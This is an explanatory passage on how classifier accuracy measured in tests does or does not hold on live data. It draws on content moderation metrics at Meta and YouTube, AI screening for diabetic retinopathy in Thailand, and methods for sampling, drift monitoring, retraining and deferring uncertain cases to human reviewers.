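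These figures don't contradict each other, because the proactive rate leaves out all the hate speech that stays up. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and the company removes 500. Its software found 485 of these before anyone reported them, and users reported the other 15.

proactive rate = 485 / 500 = 97%

share of hateful posts removed = 500 / 10,000 = 5%

If the company stops reading users' reports, it removes only the 485 posts. Its proactive rate rises to 100%, although it removes less hate speech than before. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech.

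Facebook replied that the internal estimates covered only automated removals and left out posts that it shows to fewer people without removing. It preferred to measure prevalence, the share of views that are of hate speech. That was about five in every 10,000, almost 50% lower than nine months earlier. Prevalence is a better measure of what users see, but it depends on how much hate people post as well as on how well the classifier works. The internal estimates are closer to recall, though they are based on views and recall is normally based on posts.

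The same distinction matters for Meta's newer claim that AI finds 10% more violations than people do. The figure presumably comes from posts that both the AI and the reviewers judged. Most posts never reach a reviewer, so it doesn't measure the share of all violations on the platform that Meta finds.

### Error rates under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by language. These figures could help with two of the gaps in Meta's claims, since they would separate automated decisions from human ones and one language from another. But they may be less precise than this suggests. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, warns that some of its data could not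 be limited to Facebook.

A platform could measure its errors by the share of automated removals it later reverses, but this measure has the same weakness as YouTube's 1.4%. Suppose software removes a million posts and is wrong about 100,000 of them. If a tenth of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and all of them win, the reversal rate is 1%. If the platform then makes appealing harder and only 3% of those users appeal, the rate falls to 0.3%, although the true error rate is still 10%. If Meta's employees are right that it has become harder to reverse a wrong decision, a falling reversal rate would not show that the software was making fewer errors.

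Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it could review the content. This is good evidence that independent review corrects many mistakes, but it is not an error rate for automated moderation. The figure is far above the 9% of removals that Meta counts as wrong on Facebook, but people choose which decisions to dispute, and the disputes cover several platforms. They also include posts that a platform left up, and decisions made by humans as well as automated ones.

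### Screening for eye disease in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, which doctors can usually prevent if they find the damage early. Nurses can photograph the retina, but many countries have too few specialists to examine all the photographs.

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a Google classifier on about 128,000 photographs and tested it on two separate collections. The reference label for each test photograph was the majority opinion of at least seven eye doctors. They reported results at two thresholds, one chosen to avoid false alarms and the other to avoid missing disease.

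| Test collection | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1 | Fewer false alarms | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| EyePACS-1 | Fewer misses | 97.5% | 6.6% |
| Messidor-2 | Fewer false alarms | 87.0% | 1.5% |
| Messidor-2 | Fewer misses | 96.1% | 6.1% |

The classifier did about as well as the individual eye doctors. But these figures cover only photographs clear enough for the doctors to grade fully, which excludes about 12% of the photographs in EyePACS-1.

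Before using the system in Thailand, researchers tested it on about 25,000 older photographs from the country's national screening programme. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) reported in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program* that it caught 97% of cases needing referral, while the people who normally graded the photographs caught 74%. Its false-positive rate was 4%, compared with 2% for the graders. The first result therefore held up on Thai photographs.

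Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed the system at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%, for poor quality. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so some pictures came out blurred or dim. Slow internet connections also delayed the results. When the system rejected a photograph, the protocol was to refer the patient to a specialist, who might be far away, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. For this reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

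These rejections limited how much the system could help, though they did not make the accuracy figures false. If a classifier gives an answer for 79% of photographs and is right on 95% of those, only about 75% of all photographs get a correct answer. Rejecting a poor photograph is still safer than guessing, because a patient wrongly told they have no disease could lose their sight.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy on new patients at nine clinics. The screening ran from December 2018 to March 2020, overlapping with the visits by Beede and colleagues. The table compares the system with Thai retina specialists at detecting sight-threatening disease.

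| | System | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Recall | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| False-positive rate | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The system was at least as accurate as the specialists on live patients, much as the earlier tests had suggested. Subtracting these figures from those of 2016 would not show how much accuracy it lost, because the 2016 test also counted milder disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients to a specialist, for reasons that included ungradable photographs and poor eyesight as well as signs of retinopathy. The system therefore saved specialists less work than its accuracy might suggest.

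The test result was more likely to hold in practice here than in moderation, for several reasons. A damaged retina looks much the same from one year to the next, while abusive language changes and the people who write it try to avoid detection. The system could reject photographs unlike the ones it had judged well, although this meant extra journeys for patients. The researchers had also tested it on Thai photographs before the clinics used it.

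They then measured its accuracy again on live patients, checking both it and the people who would otherwise have done the work against labels from outside specialists. YouTube, by contrast, learned about many of its wrongful removals only because users appealed.

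## How can one find out whether the result holds on live inputs?

The researchers in Thailand could tell that their system still worked because outside specialists checked its answers on new patients. A company that moderates millions of posts a day can check only a tiny share of them. The company can make its test harder before release, and after release it can label some live posts or watch for warning signs that don't require labels.

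### Harder tests before release

The easiest improvement is to split the labelled posts by time instead of at random. The company might train on posts up to June, then test on those from July, August and September separately. If accuracy falls from month to month, the company learns roughly how long the classifier will stay accurate. The drop can be large, as Jin and colleagues found with one set of English tweets. But such a split reveals only changes that have already happened. A test on comments from 2019, for example, could not have shown how well a classifier would work during the pandemic.

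When inputs come from separate places, testers can keep whole hospitals or cameras out of the training data and test the classifier on inputs from them. Zech and colleagues found the X-ray shortcut partly this way. The number of places matters more than the number of inputs. Ten thousand X-rays from one new hospital give a precise estimate of accuracy there, but they count as only one example for predicting accuracy at the next hospital. If developers keep adjusting the classifier until it does well at the new hospital, they can no longer use that hospital to test how well it works in unfamiliar places.

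Scoring each slice separately, such as a language or a type of post, can reveal weaknesses that don't show in the average. But slices are often small. With 200 posts in a language and an accuracy of 94.5%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. A company that examines 40 languages should also expect about two of them to differ significantly from the average by chance. It can only examine slices that somebody has thought to define, so it can't check separately how the classifier handles a meme nobody has noticed yet.

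The company can check whether the classifier still beats people by having both judge the same fresh posts. The reviewers shouldn't see the classifier's verdicts, because they might go along with them, which would raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Experts then settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from whom. With only two categories, posts on which both sides agree can't affect the lead, because both are right or both are wrong. In the first invented test, the classifier and the reviewer disagreed on 800 of 10,000 posts, so the experts could have established the 1.4-point lead by judging only those 800.

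That shortcut would miss the 220 posts that both got wrong, so the experts should also check a random sample of the agreements. If the company mixes in some posts from last year's test, it can also find out whether its reviewers have become stricter or more lenient.

### Labelling a random sample of live posts

Once the classifier is in use, the most direct check is to draw posts at random from everything users publish, including posts the classifier did not flag, and have people label them. This can detect any kind of shift, even a change in the rules, as long as the labellers apply the current rules correctly.

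One can check accuracy with a fairly small sample. When the meme grew to 15% of posts, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 90.4%, and a thousand labelled posts would usually be enough to detect that drop. Measuring precision, the figure Meta publishes, also takes little labelling because people need to label only flagged posts.

Recall is much more expensive when violations are rare. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about ten violating ones. If the classifier catches nine of them, its measured recall is 90%, but the true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. To estimate a recall of 90% to within three points, the company needs

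n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

violating posts, and it would have to label about 384,000 random posts to find that many. At 30 seconds per post, this would take 3,200 hours of work. If the company wanted the same precision for each language, it would have to repeat the exercise in each one.

### Getting more out of each label

The classifier's scores can help the company choose which posts to label, since violating posts are more common among those with high scores. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million live posts are violating, and the classifier flags 900 of those 1,000. Suppose 80 of the 100 it misses score just below the threshold and the other 20 score very low. The company groups the posts by score and picks 10,000 to label, taking a much larger share of the high-scoring ones. To correct for this, it weights each labelled post by the number of posts in its group divided by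 the number labelled in that group.

| Score | Posts | Violating | Labelled | Violating posts found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 50,850 | 900 | 3,000 | 53 | 17 |
| Just below it | 49,150 | 80 | 3,000 | 5 | 16 |
| Low | 900,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.1 | 225 |

The company now finds about 58 violating posts instead of ten. With 53 in the first group, five in the second and none in the third, it estimates that the classifier caught about 898 violating posts and missed 82. That is a recall of 92%, compared with a true figure of 90%.

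The weak point is the group with low scores. About one sample in twelve will include one of the group's 20 violating posts. That post counts as 225 posts, and estimated recall drops to 75%. Sampling the group is still worthwhile because posts in new slang are likely to end up there. If 500 such posts appeared, true recall would fall to 60%. A sample of 4,000 low-scoring posts would include at least one of them about nine times in ten, but a company that labelled only high-scoring posts would not detect the drop.

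Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a classifier's answers in a different way. They apply it to a large number of unlabelled inputs, then use a small labelled sample to correct the result. The estimate of an average, such as the share of violating posts, is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where f is the classifier's answer (1 for "violating", 0 for "harmless"), x̃ᵢ are the N unlabelled posts, and xᵢ are the n posts with labels yᵢ. The first term is the share of posts the classifier flags. The second is the amount by which it flags too many or too few, measured on the labelled posts.

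Suppose users have reported a million posts, and the classifier flags 13.5% of them. Among 1,000 labelled posts drawn from the same million, it flags 135, although only 100 are violating. It therefore flags 3.5 points too many, and the estimate is 13.5% − 3.5% = 10%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. If the classifier's errors are as common as in the first invented test, this comes to about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the labels alone. Without the classifier, the company would need nearly 1,700 labels to do as well.

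In one application, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, while the ordinary method needed 449. For health insurance data, the reduction was proportionally much smaller, from 6,653 labels to 5,569. When they treated the predictions as correct, the resulting interval missed the true value in every application.

The method can also make an estimate worse. On the whole site, where one post in 1,000 is a violation, the classifier raises about 50 false alarms for every violation. With 10,000 labels, correcting for these false alarms adds so much noise that the margin of error is 0.43 points, about seven times the 0.06 points from using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) largely solves this problem by using the data to set how much weight the predictions get. It describes the weighted version as "essentially never worse"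 than using only the labels.

In the basic version, the labelled and unlabelled posts must come from the same population, and the classifier must not have trained on the labelled ones. The company therefore can't use last year's test labels to correct this month's figures.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labeling posts takes time, so companies would like to detect problems without labels. They can compare recent posts with those from the test, for example by counting words or by training a second classifier to tell old posts from new. If the second classifier succeeds on posts it hasn't seen before, the inputs have changed. The change may be harmless, as when users discuss an election and the original classifier handles political posts well. But even a small change can cause many more errors if it affects the kinds of posts the original classifier is worst at.

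Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate a classifier's accuracy on live inputs from its confidence. In the first invented test, the classifier was wrong on 5.5% of posts, so their method finds the confidence level below which 5.5% of the test posts fall. These needn't be the posts the classifier got wrong, as only the number has to match. The method then finds the share of live posts that fall below the same level. If 12% do, it estimates the live accuracy at 88%.

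This works well for some changes. For natural variations on ImageNet photographs, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points after the researchers had adjusted the confidence scores using familiar data. For online comments in the Civil Comments collection, the average error was about seven points. The other methods they tried did worse, but an error of that size is still five times the invented classifier's lead over the reviewer. The estimates were worst when the categories included kinds of object missing from the training data. Average errors then ranged from 7 to 18 points, because classifiers can assign high confidence to objects unlike any in their training data.

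In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) ask a narrower question: has accuracy fallen by more than an acceptable margin? For the company, their method would work like this:

1. The company runs the classifier on labelled posts that it used for neither training nor testing. For each post it records signals such as the classifier's confidence and the gap between its two highest scores.
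2. It fits a formula (a logistic regression) that turns these signals into the probability that the classifier is right.
3. It averages this probability over the test posts, and again over a sample of unlabelled live posts.
4. It runs a statistical test that starts from the assumption that the live average is lower by more than the margin. If the data contradict this, the verdict is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

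Suppose the margin is two points and the averages are 94.5% for the test posts and 93.8% for the live ones. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of ten points and each sample has 10,000 posts, the test statistic is about 9, far above the 1.6 or so needed for "suitable". With only 100 live posts, the statistic is 1.3 and the verdict is "inconclusive", so a company can't pass by providing too little data.

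Pouget and colleagues tested the method on satellite images from other years and regions, among other data. Accuracy had fallen by more than three points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and with a margin of zero, the method never returned "suitable" in any of those. They also tested it on Civil Comments, but only on comments from the same population as the training data, so that test gives little evidence about how the method handles changing language.

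The guarantee depends on the formula from the second step being as reliable on live posts as on the old ones. If it isn't, the company can correct the margin m:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_live

Here Δ is the amount by which the formula overestimates accuracy. If the formula is right on the test posts but overestimates accuracy by three points on live ones, a margin of two points becomes −1. The live average would then have to be at least one point higher than the test average. But measuring Δ_live requires labelled live posts. Pouget and colleagues left the correction out of their experiments because such labels may not be available.

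They also exclude label shift and people who try to get past the filter, both of which are common in moderation. And the method monitors average accuracy, which hardly depends on recall when violations are rare. If one in 1,000 items is a violation, a classifier whose recall fell from 90% to zero would lose only 0.09 percentage points of accuracy.

### Identical posts with different correct answers

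The main limitation of these methods is that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy from unlabelled live inputs without an assumption that determines the correct labels. Garg and colleagues prove this, so better signals can't remove the limitation.

Suppose that in the test, a fifth of the posts contain a certain word, and half of those posts are violating while no others are. A classifier that flags every post with the word is right 90% of the time. A month later, 40% of posts contain the word. If half of these are violating, the classifier wrongly flags 20% of all posts, and its accuracy has fallen to 80%. But perhaps more abusive users have joined while everyone else writes as they did before. In the test, one harmless post in nine contained the word. If that is still true, 32.5% of all posts are violating and another 7.5% are harmless but contain the word, so accuracy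 has risen to 92.5%. If posts differ only in whether they contain the word, the company would see the same unlabelled posts in both cases.

A company can change its rules without any change in the posts. In the slogan example, the new ban lowered the classifier's accuracy, but the classifier gave every post the same score as the day before. Any program that estimates accuracy from only the posts and the scores will produce the same estimate before and after the ban. The company at least knows when it has changed a rule and can relabel posts straight away, but nobody notifies it when users give an old word a new meaning.

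### Drift that an overall monitor missed

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran seven monitors side by side. They trained a classifier on older Civil Comments and compared its results on held-out comments from the original data with its results on comments from 2017. In a second experiment, they trained the classifier on Jigsaw comments and applied it to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech meant to be hard for classifiers. The table shows how much each measure changed and which monitors raised an alarm.

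| What the monitor measures | Needs people's labels | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in overall wording | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Share of comments flagged | No | −0.1 points | +16.5 points (alarm) |
| Share attacking people's identity | Yes | +3.3 points (alarm) | – |
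| Average rating for such attacks | Yes | +0.031 (alarm) | – |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all | Yes | +1.2 points (alarm) | +13.1 points (alarm) |

In the later Civil Comments, attacks on people's identity had become more common and the classifier missed more toxic comments, but the overall wording had hardly changed. Xin and colleagues conclude that a single overall monitor is not enough. Every monitor that raised an alarm in this experiment relied on people's labels. The four that could run without labels detected nothing, so a company using only those would have had no warning.

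The classifier also had not become much worse on the 2017 comments. It caught 84.5% of the toxic ones, and the researchers had set its threshold to catch at least 85% of the older ones if possible. The wording monitor's threshold of 0.30 was also very high. Even DynaHate didn't reach it, although the classifier was right on only 56% of those texts. A lower threshold would have caught that change but would also have raised more false alarms. The other automatic monitors did detect DynaHate, which suggests that they are useful for large shifts.

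### Retraining

When a check finds a problem, the usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on newer data. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, measured how much this helped over a year on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their classifier predicted which new questions would attract many views. They measured its ROC AUC, the probability that it scores a popular question above an unpopular one.

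The score of a version trained only at the start fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. That is worse than guessing, so some features that had marked popular questions probably came to mark unpopular ones. A version retrained every 13 weeks on all the data so far mostly scored between 0.65 and 0.70. Its score rose to around 0.80 at each retraining, but most of that gain faded before the next.

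Interest in a question probably changes faster than the meaning of an insult, so a moderation classifier may not get worse this quickly. View counts are also free labels, whereas a moderation company has to pay people for new ones. If the company saves money by labelling only the posts its classifier flags, the new training data will contain none of the slang the classifier misses. The random and weighted samples described above avoid this problem, but the company shouldn't test a new version of the classifier on the posts used to train it.

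Xin and colleagues retrained the classifier with only 800 examples, chosen mainly from toxic comments it was likely to miss and harmless ones it was likely to flag. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on the later Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Judging from the published figures, however, the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged on DynaHate also rose, from about 63% to 71%, so part of the gain in recall there came from flagging more texts of both kinds. On Civil Comments that share stayed at about 21%, so the classifier did get better there.

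They also report that their selection worked better than 800 random examples, half toxic and half harmless. That comparison is doubtful because the two versions' figures seem to come from test sets with different shares of toxic comments. Their version has a higher recall but also misses more toxic comments, which can't happen if both are tested on the same set.

Retraining changes a classifier, so the old test result no longer applies. In the camera-trap study by Jeon and colleagues, ordinary training on local pictures made the model worse at all 20 cameras. The company should therefore compare the old and new versions on recent posts before switching.

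### Passing uncertain cases to people

The company can also let the classifier decide only the posts it is likely to get right and send the others to reviewers. In the meme example, the classifier was better on familiar posts and the reviewer was better on new ones. If the classifier handled the 9,500 familiar posts and the reviewer handled the 500 new ones, they would get 9,170 + 425 = 9,595 of the 10,000 right, or 96.0%, which is better than either could do alone.

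If the meme grew to 30% of posts, the combination would still be right on 93.1%, compared with 84.4% for the classifier alone, but the reviewers would have six times as much work. The arrangement also depends on recognising the new posts, usually by the classifier's low confidence. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence, and then the post never reaches a reviewer.

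The best rule is to pass a post to the reviewer if the reviewer is more likely than the classifier to get it right. Most such systems assume that a reviewer's chance of being right stays the same over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose false-positive rate on mammograms was about 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. Among people who had labelled simple photographs, they found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session.

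Their system learns how an expert's accuracy tends to change during a session. It also tracks whether the expert was right on recent cases, and sends the expert fewer cases when they are doing badly. They tested it on 24,783 tweets with three simulated experts. One got steadily worse, one improved and then tired, and one improved with practice.

| Simulated expert | Ordinary system | System that allows for changes |
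|---|---|---|
| Gets steadily worse | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Improves, then tires | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

These gains of about one point may not carry over to real moderators. The simulated experts were equally likely to be wrong on any tweet, whereas real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult posts, such as those in a dialect they don't speak. Mou and colleagues also chose experts whose accuracy crossed the classifier's at least once, so changing who decided always helped. The only test with real people's answers used simple photographs. In that test, the system gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points with three annotators, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

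The method can adjust when a moderator gets tired, but it assumes that the task itself doesn't change, so it can't adjust to changes such as a new insult. It also estimates how well a moderator is doing only from the cases it sends them, so once it stops sending cases to a tired moderator, it may not detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check.
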